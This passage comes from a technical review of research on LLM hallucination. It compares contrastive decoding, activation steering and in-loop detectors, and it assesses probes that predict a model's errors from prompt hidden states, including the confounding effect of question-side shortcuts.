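| LLaMA 33B, smaller model as amateur | 81.5% | 45.0% | 36.7% |
| LLaMA 33B, DoLa | 56.4% | 92.4% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, greedy | 88.9% | 42.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DoLa | 79.1% | 66.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PruneCD | 92.8% | 85.2% | 79.0% |

DoLa raised the combined score of both models but lowered their truthfulness. LLaMA 33B declined 38% of the questions under ordinary decoding but only 8% with DoLa, so it gave many more informative answers and also more false ones. Contrastive decoding with a smaller model as the amateur raised the share of declined questions to 63%. DoLa raised truthfulness by 4 to 12 percentage points on the other three sizes of LLaMA. But a higher combined score doesn't by itself show that a model makes fewer false statements.

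PruneCD, Yu and colleagues' own method, raised both scores. Its amateur is the same model with several layers skipped. The researchers skipped the layers whose removal most reduced accuracy on a validation set from TruthfulQA, so this benchmark favours their method. PruneCD gained very little over greedy decoding on two other sets of questions, which the chat model answered from memory. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, greedy decoding scored 67.0%, DoLa 67.3% and PruneCD 67.5%. Two other decoding methods scored between greedy decoding and PruneCD. The pattern was similar on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, with scores of 37.0%, 37.3% and 37.6%.

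DoLa does so little here partly because its amateur's predictions contain almost no information. An even spread of probability over Llama 3's vocabulary has an entropy of 11.76 nats. DoLa's early-layer predictions on 1,000 trivia prompts averaged 11.75 nats, compared with 1.37 for the full model. Subtracting an almost even spread shifts all the log-probabilities by nearly the same amount, so the order of the candidates barely changes. PruneCD's amateur skips some middle layers but still runs the last ones, which give the prediction its final shape. Its predictions average 2.27 nats, and about 15 of its 25 most probable tokens are also in the full model's top 25, compared with an average of less than one for DoLa's amateur.

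An almost flat amateur distribution can't explain DoLa's large effect on TruthfulQA. DoLa may have used later layers on that benchmark, since Yu and colleagues tuned every method separately for each benchmark. DoLa also includes a penalty on repeated tokens, which could affect long answers more than short trivia answers.

Early-layer contrasts have a different problem in other languages. Zhu and colleagues found that when Mistral 7B worked on mathematics problems in Chinese, it predicted hardly any Chinese tokens before its last few layers. The amateur's predictions were therefore mostly in another language and of little use for comparison. DoLa lowered Llama 3 8B's average accuracy across 11 languages from 38.5% to 37.9%, while skipping layers raised it to 42.7%. In English, results for DoLa on the school mathematics test GSM8K conflict. Zhu and colleagues found that DoLa lowered Llama 3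 8B's accuracy from 55.4% to 49.6%, whereas Yu and colleagues found that it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.2%, and that PruneCD raised it to 81.4%.

Results are more favourable on multiple-choice tests. The model writes nothing in these tests, and a program checks which answer option the model gives the highest probability, so a better score may not mean that the model writes better answers. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, report that DoLa raised the share of TruthfulQA questions with the right option on top from 30.8% to 35.1% for Mistral 7B and from 31.5% to 36.8% for Gemma 7B, both without chat training. Their own versions, which choose the early layer from attention patterns, did about as well or slightly better on most measures. For the chat model Llama 3.1 8B, Yu and colleagues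 found almost no change in the share of questions with the right option on top, from 38.6% to 38.7%.

Google Research makes the strongest claims for a decoding method that works on text. *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) describes SLED, which takes a weighted average of the predictions from all layers. In their example, the model is asked for the capital of British Columbia, and SLED raises the probability of Victoria above that of the more famous Vancouver. They report accuracy gains of up to 16% over both ordinary decoding and DoLa on two difficult datasets, with models including Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. Decoding takes only about 4% longer than with DoLa. It is odd that both methods work, since DoLa treats an early layer's prediction as something to remove, while SLED treats it as additional evidence. Perhaps early layers help with some questions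 and mislead on others, in which case neither method is right for every question.

In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026), an independent researcher, compared several methods on Llama 3 8B's written answers and found no benefit. Sun measured the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative. The best of seven DoLa settings scored 60.0%, against 61.0% for greedy decoding on the same 200 questions. Contrastive decoding scored 57.0%, against 59.0% for greedy decoding on 100 questions. Differences this small could easily be chance. Sun also had to write a new implementation of DoLa because the official code doesn't run with Llama 3. The results are stronger evidence against gains as large as those first reported than they are evidence of harm.

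Sun also increased the strength of contrastive decoding, α, from 0.1 to 2.0. The share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, while truthfulness stayed between 84% and 93% with no trend. Asking the model to reason before answering raised the combined score by 12 points on 200 questions, far more than any method that adjusted individual tokens.

The choice of grader can affect scores more than the choice of decoding method. When Sun had different models grade the same greedy answers to all 817 questions, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 61.1% and GPT-6 Astra 39.4%. A difference of a few points between two papers that use different graders therefore means little.

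Contrastive decoding has a better case when the prompt contains the answer. Huang and Chen tested Delta on Llama 3.1 8B with and without sampling:

| Test | Greedy | Greedy with Delta | Sampling | Sampling with Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.3% | 48.1% | 35.4% | 43.2% |
| Natural Questions | 14.9% | 14.6% | 9.3% | 11.8% |
| SQuAD v1.1 | 58.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| SQuAD v2 | 41.3% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 46.2% |

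The first two rows repeat the pattern from the image tests. Delta gains 7.8 points on TriviaQA under sampling but still does worse than plain greedy decoding. In the two SQuAD tests, which ask questions about a supplied passage, Delta beats greedy decoding as well, so a shift towards greedy decoding can't explain those gains.

Half of the questions in SQuAD v2 have no answer in the passage, and most of the improvement there comes from them. Under greedy decoding, Delta raised the share of these questions that the model handled correctly from 23.6% to 38.2%. On questions that do have an answer, its score fell from 59.1% to 57.5%. A push towards "no answer" would produce the same pattern, just as a push towards "Yes" did in the image tests. Adding a fixed bonus for "no answer" would be an easy way to check. The gain of three points on SQuAD v1.1, where every question has an answer, is harder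 to explain this way.

Other contrastive methods may not help even when the model is given a text to work from. Presacan, Nik and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation*, compared 11 decoding methods on translation, summarization, question answering, dialogue and image captions, with 100 examples of each. With the best model for each task, DoLa scored slightly above greedy decoding on summaries and slightly below it on the other four tasks. The scores measure how closely the output resembles a reference text, so a summary with the wrong dose can still score well. Across all tasks, methods without randomness did slightly better than sampling. Greedy decoding is therefore a strong baseline that needs no extra computation, whereas DoLa slowed Llama 3.1 8B from 35.8 to 30.8 tokens per second in Yu and colleagues' test.

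### Steering the hidden states at every step

Contrastive decoding changes the logits after the model has computed them. Inference-time intervention, which a different Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes the model's internal activations before that. As *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises it, the method uses probes to find signals of truthfulness in attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention. It then shifts the activations in the direction that the probes associate with true statements:

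h′ = h + s · v

Here h is the activation, v is the direction and s is the strength of the shift. The method applies this shift at every token, although a developer could apply it only once, before the first word.

Early tests showed large gains. According to Sun, the method raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an early chat version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA. Chuang and colleagues list a rise from 30.4% to 49.1% for LLaMA 7B, a larger gain than DoLa's, but the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with one right option hardly changed, from 25.6% to 25.9%. In Sun's own test on Llama 3 8B, the best of four strengths scored 56.0%, two points below greedy decoding. Sun again used only 100 questions and a new implementation, so the result is weak evidence of harm, but it shows no sign of the earlier gains.

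There are two reasons to expect smaller gains on other tasks. First, the original results relied on probes trained on TruthfulQA questions, and Orgad and colleagues found that probes for errors often fail on tasks unlike those they were trained on. A direction that steers a model away from popular myths may not help it answer a question about an obscure birthplace. Second, the shift is the same whether or not the model is about to make a mistake. Later layers can respond to it differently in different sentences, so it is not quite equivalent to adding a fixed number to the logit for "Yes". But a shift that makes a model more cautious in general, like the "unknown" feature in Gemma, can raise a truthfulness score without improving the model's knowledge.

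### Detectors inside the loop

A detector can instead check each candidate token and intervene only when it finds a problem. *LettucePrevent* (2026), a Hugging Face community article by Leon Beccard based on a master's thesis, describes a system that does this for answers drawn from supplied documents. At each step, the system checks each of the most probable next tokens against the documents and lowers the logits of those that would add something unsupported before the model chooses one. To save time, it can skip the check when the top token's probability is above a set level.

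The simplest version checks only numbers, rejecting any string of digits that doesn't appear in the source. It needs no training. Beccard tested it on 942 summarisation prompts.

| Model | Unsupported numbers, ordinary decoding | With the number check | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68 | 23 | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 157 | 22 | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 71 | 25 | 6% |

These counts cover only numbers written as digits. With the check in place, some models spelled numbers out instead, and if those are included, the reduction is 52% for Qwen and 65% for Mistral. About two dozen digit errors per model also remained in the output. Beccard suspects that beam search is the cause, because it extends several versions of the text in parallel, and a number rejected in one version can return in another.

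The check can't distinguish a made-up number from a calculated one. If a report gives revenue of 2,400 million in 2021 and 3,100 million in 2022, and the user asks how much revenue rose, the right answers are 700 million and 29%. Neither number is in the report, so the system blocks both. It also accepts 2,400 million as the figure for 2022, because that number appears in the report. The check suits tasks in which the model should copy figures, such as summarising an invoice, but not analysis.

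A second version uses a small neural network with 68 million parameters to look for any unsupported claim. Most hallucination detectors read a complete answer in both directions, so they perform poorly on half a sentence. Beccard's detector reads only from left to right, so later words don't change how it classifies a token. It did better on unfinished text than two existing detectors, but its F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was only 0.39. It can catch at most about 44% of the unsupported tokens. Each false alarm also does harm by forcing the model to use a word it had ranked lower.

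The neural version reduced unsupported passages by 26.6% for Llama 2, from 2,837 to 2,082 on 450 prompts. It reduced them by 3.7% for Qwen and increased them by 1.7% for Mistral, but neither change was statistically significant. The detector added 72 seconds to Llama 2's average answer time, making it more than eight times as long. Another automatic detector counted the unsupported passages, so the reduction partly measures agreement between the two detectors.

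The Hugging Face article attributes the difference between models to how they split text into tokens. The detector was trained on text split by Llama 3.1's tokenizer, and Beccard argues that it works only on models that split text similarly. This explanation is doubtful, because Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and Llama 3.1's has about 128,000. Llama 2 was also the only model for which the detector ran at every step. For the other two, it skipped many steps at which the model was confident. If confident errors are common, the detector needs to check those steps. Running it on all three models without skipping would test directly whether skipping matters.

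A detector that reads the model's hidden states would take much less time. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B as it answered questions about supplied passages. One check took 1.6 to 6.7 milliseconds, while generating an answer took about 4.3 seconds. Even if a probe ran after each of 96 tokens, the checks would add at most about 0.6 seconds. The researchers suggest that such probes could warn of an error before the model writes it, but they don't claim to have achieved this. Their probes read the hidden states of the whole answer, so they would need training on unfinished answers before they could stop one halfway.

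## Predicting an error before the first word

A probe can run before the model writes any of the answer, because the prompt's hidden states are already available. If the probe predicts an error, the system can decline to answer, look for a source or pass the question to a stronger model, instead of generating an answer it would have thrown away.

### How to build a probe on the prompt

Suppose a company wants such warnings for a trivia chatbot. It collects a few thousand questions with known answers, has the model answer them, and marks each answer right or wrong. It also stores the hidden states the model computed for each question before answering. It then trains a classifier to predict the marks from the hidden states and tests the classifier on questions held out of training. When a user asks a new question, the classifier computes a risk score from that question's hidden states before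 the model outputs its first token.

The classifier can be very simple. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token over all the questions a model got right, and did the same for those it got wrong. The difference between the averages gives a direction, w = μ_right − μ_wrong, and a new question's score is its position along that direction:

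score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages, so a positive score means the hidden state h lies on the "right" side. On trivia questions, this worked well with as few as 160 labelled examples, and 2,560 examples worked as well as 48,540. The signal was weak in early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network.

Anyone who builds a probe has to choose which tokens to read, which layer to read them at, and what to count as an error. Most later methods change one of these choices.

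### From rating a name to rating a request

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, predicted a model's accuracy for each name rather than for each question. Their probe, KEEN, reads the hidden state at the last token of a name in a prompt such as "This document describes Napoleon" and averages it over three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. A linear function and a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, then predict what share of questions about Napoleon the model will answer correctly.

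The researchers used 3,472 names with about five questions each. In six older models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, the predicted share correlated with the actual share at 0.58 to 0.68. The number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page correlated with the actual share at only 0.25 to 0.32. KEEN also predicted FActScore, the share of facts in a generated biography that Wikipedia supports, with correlations of 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B. But for Vicuna's biographies, the logarithm of page visits did almost as well (0.65).

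KEEN seems to measure the knowledge a model has stored more than the answers it will give. When Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on paragraphs about one subject, it got worse at answering questions about others. They selected 85 subjects for which average accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24 while the KEEN score had barely changed (0.46 before, 0.49 after). When they copied the hidden states of the subject's name from a middle layer into the second-to-last layer, accuracy returned almost to its old level. The facts were still stored, but the later layers no longer produced them. A probe on the name can therefore miss errors that arise during recall.

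A single score for a name is also too coarse for many uses. KEEN might predict that 55% of a model's claims about Napoleon will be true, but not whether the model will correctly name the military academy he attended. Some questions, such as "How does exercise influence mental health?", contain no name to score.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, read the last token of the whole request, so their probe could cover 15 kinds of task, including translation, summarisation and dialogue. They had Llama 2 7B respond to requests from more than 700 datasets and graded the responses with three automatic measures, counting a response as faithful or hallucinated only if all three agreed. This probably made prediction easier, because it left out borderline responses.

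The probe's accuracy in predicting these labels averaged 84.3% across tasks, with 74.2% on dialogue and 96.0% on converting numbers. The probe took 0.05 seconds per request, compared with 3.37 seconds to generate a response of up to 50 tokens. It transferred poorly between tasks. A probe trained on question answering was 73.3% accurate on new question-answering datasets and 65.1% on translation, and one trained on translation was only 37.5% accurate on question answering. Transfer between models worked better. When Ji and colleagues used the hidden states of Mistral 7B to predict Llama 2's errors in question answering, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 81.0%.

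### FactCheckmate

Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024), in *FACTCHECKMATE*, built a detector for short factual answers. It reads every token of the question at one layer, usually in the middle of the model or later, and averages their hidden states into a single list of numbers. A neural network with two layers then turns this average into a probability that the answer will be wrong:

risk = σ(MLP((h₁ + h₂ + … + h_I) / I))

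Here I is the number of tokens in the question, MLP is the small network and σ is the sigmoid. The researchers also tried taking the largest value in each position, or only the last token, but averaging usually worked best. (FactCheckmate can also adjust a hidden state when it expects an error, in an attempt to prevent it.)

The questions came from Natural Questions, the academic test MMLU, the medical entrance test MedMCQA and the school mathematics test GSM8K. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. For each model, the researchers then kept about equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. They tested 15 models this way, and also tested the detector with the end of the question hidden.

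| Question set | Accuracy across 15 models, whole question | Llama 3 8B, whole question | Last token hidden | Last three tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 70.2–78.6% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 66.8% |
| MMLU | 79.6–96.9% | 94.0% | 87.5% | 77.3% |
| MedMCQA | 67.6–79.3% | 76.3% | 74.3% | 67.3% |
| GSM8K | 66.0–80.4% | 72.5% | 72.9% | 66.2% |

Accuracy remains well above 50% even without the question's last three tokens, so part of the signal is present before the question is complete. That part could reflect the model's unfamiliarity with a name near the start, or merely a topic on which the model often fails.

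The MMLU results look too good. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, but the study used it as open questions with one reference answer. If the model can't see the options, a question that begins "Which of the following" may be nearly impossible to answer with an exact match, and a classifier could learn to recognise that wording. This might explain why errors were much easier to predict on MMLU than on the other sets, but it is only a guess. The test sets were also small. GSM8K had 156 test questions, so an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

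Accuracy on balanced data can also overstate how useful a detector is in practice. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 75% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, and the chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. The detector will flag 75 wrong answers and 225 right ones, so three in four warnings will be false alarms.

FactCheckmate's classifier does not work on a model it wasn't trained on. When Alnuhait and colleagues trained it on one of three models and tested it on another, its accuracy was between 48% and 52%. This is unsurprising, because the numbers in a hidden state have no shared meaning across separately trained models. When they trained it on all three together, its accuracy on those same models was between 69% and 76%.

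A single classifier also seems to struggle to cover several kinds of question, even when it is trained on examples of each. For Llama 2 7B, a classifier trained on Natural Questions and MMLU was 58.8% accurate on the medical questions, and adding medical questions to its training set raised accuracy only to 59.3%. A classifier trained on medical questions alone was 72.9% accurate, so the unfamiliar subject was not the main cause of the mixed classifier's lower accuracy.

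### Predicting a probability instead of a verdict

FactCheckmate labels each question by a single answer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, argue that this discards information, because a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Suppose a model's greedy answer about when a bridge opened is right, but 6 of 10 sampled answers are wrong. The single-answer label is 0, the same as for a question the model always gets right, whereas their label is 0.6, the share of sampled answers that are wrong.

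They define the risk p* as the probability that an answer sampled at temperature 1 is wrong, and estimate it from N samples:

ŷ = number of wrong answers / N

They prove that no other unbiased estimate of p* has a lower variance than ŷ, the fraction of sampled answers that are wrong. Each sample is independently wrong with probability p*, so ŷ equals p* on average. The order of the samples is irrelevant to estimating p*, so an estimate only needs the number of wrong answers. ŷ is the only function of that number that is unbiased for every possible p*, so by the Lehmann–Scheffé theorem it has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate. With N samples, that variance is p*(1 − p*)/N. If p* is 0.6, the estimate is typically off by about 0.15 with ten samples, compared with 0.49 with one.

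The proof assumes that the samples are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes. It also doesn't establish that p* is the right target for every chatbot. A chatbot that uses greedy decoding gives a user the same answer every time, and the old label describes that answer exactly. The new label can still help, because it adds information to the probe's training data about which right answers were nearly wrong.

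A second theorem bounds the gap between the probe's average training loss and the loss it would have on new questions if it were scored against the true risks. Part of the bound comes from sampling noise and shrinks as 1/√(mN), where m is the number of questions and N is the number of samples per question. The rest depends on m but not on N. For a fixed number of graded answers, the bound is therefore tighter with more questions and fewer samples of each. Repeated sampling makes most sense when questions with reliable reference answers are scarce.

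Miftakhova and Zaytsev also replace FactCheckmate's plain average with attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token:

αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

ĥ = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ

p̂ = σ(w · ĥ + b)

The vector q is learned, and tokens whose hidden states align with it get more weight. The weights αⱼ add up to 1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, a plain average gives each token a weight of 0.5%, while attention pooling can give most of the weight to a few tokens. The last line turns the weighted average ĥ into a predicted risk p̂, using learned weights w and a constant b.

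Training adjusts q, w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss over M questions:

L = −(1/M) Σᵢ [ŷᵢ ln p̂ᵢ + (1 − ŷᵢ) ln(1 − p̂ᵢ)]

The bridge question has a label of 0.6, so a prediction of 0.6 gives the lowest possible loss, about 0.67. A prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 1.42. Under the old label of 0, the same prediction would have had a loss of only 0.11, so training would have pushed the probe toward rating the question as safe.

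The researchers tested five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, none much larger than 9 billion parameters, and drew ten samples per training question. The questions came from SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. Every prompt included a passage to answer from, so the results concern reading comprehension, not recall from memory. The table gives the average AUROC over the five models, calculated from the published figures.

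| Predictor, before any answer | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of question and passage | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Linear probe, yes-or-no labels | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Attention pooling, yes-or-no labels | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Attention pooling, error-rate labels | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement comes from attention pooling, which adds 0.12 on SQuAD, while the new labels add another 0.03. The gain from the labels on SQuAD ranges from less than 0.01 for Qwen3.5 9B to 0.05 for Gemma 4 E2B. The largest gain on any dataset is 0.08, for Qwen2.5 3B on HotpotQA. Increasing the number of samples from three to ten also raises Qwen2.5 7B's AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.52 to 0.58.

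The comparison with the linear probe may make attention pooling look better than it is. The linear probe averages the last layer's hidden states and has no hidden layer of its own, so it is a weaker version of FactCheckmate's detector, which uses whichever layer works best. Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that middle layers were often the most informative. They also did not try error-rate labels with the linear probe. On HotpotQA, the AUROC for two of the five models is identical to four digits under both kinds of label, which would be very unlikely if these were separate training runs.

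Error-rate labels did badly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options. For Qwen2.5 7B, attention pooling had an AUROC of 0.74 with yes-or-no labels but only 0.57 with error rates. For the 3B model, it scored exactly 0.50 with yes-or-no labels, which suggests that training failed, and 0.54 with error rates, while the linear probe reached 0.64. Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that error-rate labels don't help when the answer is a single token. Their proof doesn't explain this, since it applies to any answer that is either right or wrong, and evidently a better estimate of the risk doesn't guarantee a better probe.

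### Changing the input to suit the probe

The probes described so far use the model's hidden states unchanged. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) introduced a method that changes them by inserting a few extra vectors among the prompt's tokens, as if they were words from outside the vocabulary. Training adjusts these vectors together with a linear classifier, while the model's parameters stay fixed. The vectors make the hidden states more useful for detecting errors. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, five inserted vectors and the classifier have only 24,577 parameters in total.

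Mrykhin and Malykh tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters on trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question type, their method, applied before the answer was written, outperformed an ordinary linear probe that had access to the finished answer. The linear probe was not always a strong baseline, since its AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.82. Still, a better way of using the prompt can evidently make up for not having the answer.

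Training takes a lot of compute because every step runs the language model. It took about 85 minutes on one high-end processor for the 8B model on trivia, and 27 hours for the 32B model on mathematics. Using the vectors may also take more compute than using an ordinary probe. They usually work best at the start of the prompt, where they affect the hidden states of everything after them, including those that produce the answer. To leave the answer unchanged, a system would have to process the prompt twice.

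The method also doesn't solve the problem of transfer to new question sets. Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors for Gemma 3 12B on two of the three question sets and tested them on the third. Prompt Embedding Probes scored 0.63 on trivia, 0.53 on medicine and 0.52 on mathematics. The linear probe scored 0.55, 0.51 and 0.57.

### Questions about images

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to eight models of roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters that read images as well as text. The researchers used 10,000 questions about images, two thirds of which had yes-or-no answers, and trained small neural networks on three kinds of hidden state.

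| What the probe reads | Average AUROC over eight models |
|---|---|
| The image alone, before the language model processes it | 0.69 |
| The language model's state at the last image token | 0.69 |
| The language model's state at the last question token | 0.87 |

Reading from the last question token gave the highest AUROC in seven of the eight models, with Gemma 3 12B scoring highest at 0.93. The exception was FastVLM, which scored 0.61 at the last question token and 0.70 at the last image token.

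In the design that Kogilathota and colleagues describe, the image comes before the question, so the hidden state at the last image token can't contain anything about what the user will ask. The probe's score of 0.69 there must come from recognising risky images, or perhaps the benchmark an image came from.

The results for separate subject areas also suggest that the overall score overstates how well the probe predicts errors. The average AUROC is 0.87 overall, but at most 0.86 within any of the eight areas. The probe therefore probably gets part of its overall score from recognising which area a question belongs to, since the models are wrong much more often in some areas than in others. They were wrong on 47% of questions about time and video, but the probe's AUROC there was 0.46, no better than guessing. On questions about knowledge and identity, where they were wrong 21% of the time,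 it was 0.69. The probe worked best on attributes such as colour, where the models were wrong only 7% of the time.

### Asking the model instead

A developer could skip the probe and ask the model whether it can answer. This needs no training data or access to hidden states, but it has worked badly in these tests. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 almost always replied that it could answer accurately, and showing it examples hardly helped. Miftakhova and Zaytsev used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the reply, and the average AUROC was at most 0.56.

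Overconfidence can't be the only reason, because AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the questions. A model that was 99% confident about the questions it got right and 95% confident about the rest would have a perfect score. These small models also rank the questions poorly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked larger models too, including Llama 3.3 70B, to state their confidence between 0 and 100%. Their trivia-trained probe predicted errors better than the stated confidence did on questions about cities, birth years, Olympic medals and simple arithmetic. Neither method worked on GSM8K's word problems.

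The comparison is somewhat unequal, since the probe is trained on thousands of graded answers and the model gets only a prompt. But probe scores do have some connection to models' answers. When models answered "I don't know" without being told that they could, the question usually had a low probe score. Gottesman and Geva found a similar link between low KEEN scores and hedged answers.

### Long answers and large models

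Most of these tests use answers of a few words. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and a single risk score can't identify which of them will be wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev used yes-or-no labels for RAGTruth, a collection of long answers based on supplied documents. Attention pooling, applied before the answer was written, reached AUROCs of 0.56 for Llama 2 7B, 0.65 for Mistral 7B and 0.67 for Llama 2 13B. KEEN's results on biographies look better, but KEEN has the easier task of predicting the average quality of everything the model writes about a person.

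Long reasoning also makes errors harder to predict, because much of what decides the answer happens after the probe has read the prompt. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, the model's success rate on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network scored 0.76 at the highest level, so the signal may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. However, the network scored only 0.67 at the middle level, and one of the three test sets, AIME 2025, has just 30 problems, so these differences are uncertain.

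The pattern was similar for programming. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether at least one of five attempts would solve a task. Their linear probes reached 0.90 and 0.91 for two small Qwen models that solved about 15% of the tasks, but at most 0.71 for GPT-OSS-20B, which solved more than three quarters. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) also finds a signal of correctness at the last prompt token, in 444 programming tasks. Because prompt length alone can help predict correctness, the study also tests the hidden states after removing whatever prompt length explains linearly.

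For models that reason at length, an alternative is to predict errors shortly after the reasoning begins. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a model that runs its layers repeatedly for each token. After 48 tokens of reasoning, a probe on the hidden states predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for simple features of the text. The test excluded cases where the model had already stated an answer. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the estimate is rough. A language model fine-tuned to read the visible text predicted which questions the model would get wrong about as well as the hidden states did.

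The evidence on model size is mixed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent signal in Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they tested. But FactCheckmate was less accurate for Llama 3 70B Instruct than for the 8B version on three of its four question sets, including medical questions, where accuracy fell from 77.3% to 67.6%. On mathematics, it was more accurate for the 70B model, at 78.8% against 74.3%.

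None of these tests covers a current frontier model. Outside researchers can't train such probes on closed models, but the companies that own them can. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note that Kadavath and colleagues tested a similar probe on older proprietary models in 2022 but didn't release code for repeating the test.

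## Whether these predictors read the model or only the question

A probe can predict errors without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. Suppose a model gets 80% of science questions right but only 40% of history questions, and users ask equal numbers of each. A classifier that recognises only the subject, and predicts right answers in science and wrong ones in history, is correct 70% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. It will also flag a question about Abraham Lincoln that the model can answer easily, because it is about history.

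Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) call such cues question-side shortcuts. The subject of a question is one, and its form is another. In the trivia set Mintaka, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions but only 40% of the questions that ask for a number. Even a faulty answer key can help a probe. The question set ParaRel accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so "mathematics", which is also correct, is marked wrong. If many questions about people's fields have this flaw, a probe can learn to predict a wrong answer whenever a question asks for a field. That raises the probe's score on ParaRel but doesn't help someone who asks about Bernoulli.

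### The word-embedding control

Alnuhait and colleagues tested this explanation for their detector, FactCheckmate. They trained the same kind of classifier on Llama 2 7B's word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer processes it. These reflect the words of the question but nothing the model has worked out from them. On medical questions from MedMCQA, this classifier was 52.3% accurate, hardly better than guessing, whereas the version that used later hidden states was 72.9% accurate. Alnuhait and colleagues concluded that question difficulty does not contribute to their detector's accuracy.

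The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. The classifier averages the embeddings of all the tokens, and a token has the same embedding in every sentence. "Did the bridge open before the tunnel?" and "Did the tunnel open before the bridge?" therefore give the classifier the same input. Judging a question's meaning and difficulty usually requires combining its words, which the model's layers do. Later hidden states contain both a much better description of the question and anything the model has recalled about the answer, and the rise from 52.3% to 72.9% could come from either.

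MedMCQA was also a poor dataset for detecting shortcuts, because its questions are all medical and so differ less in subject than those in MMLU, which covers dozens of subjects. A control on MMLU, where FactCheckmate did suspiciously well, would have been more informative. Words alone did predict errors in the programming tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues. A classifier that used only which words a task contained reached an AUROC of up to 0.86, compared with up to 0.91 for linear probes on hidden states.

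### A small encoder that never sees the model

Seo, Lee and Yeo ran a more demanding control. They recorded which questions Llama 3 8B answered correctly, then trained a classifier to predict this from the output of sBERT, a sentence encoder that turns a whole question into one list of numbers. sBERT has 22.7 million parameters, which makes it about 350 times smaller than Llama, and it has no access to Llama's hidden states. They call the classifier's score the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. Measured as AUROC, it was 0.83 on ParaRel and 0.67 to 0.70 on Mintaka, HaluEval and HotpotQA, three other sets of short-answer questions.

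To estimate how much of a probe's performance comes from the model's own knowledge, they subtract this score from the probe's:

model's share ≈ AUROC of the probe − AQE

On ParaRel, a probe on Llama's hidden states scored 0.89, which leaves only 0.06 for the model's share.

Seo, Lee and Yeo then removed the shortcuts they could identify. They dropped Mintaka's yes-or-no and numerical questions and HotpotQA's questions comparing two given things. For ParaRel, Mintaka and Explain (a set of requests for longer explanations), they also tested the probes on subjects absent from the training data. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, with differences calculated before rounding. HotpotQA's first row has a range because the study lists two values for the encoder.

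| Questions | Probe on Llama's hidden states | Sentence encoder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar subjects | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka, all questions | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, filtered, new subjects | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| HotpotQA, all questions | 0.81 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.10–0.12 |
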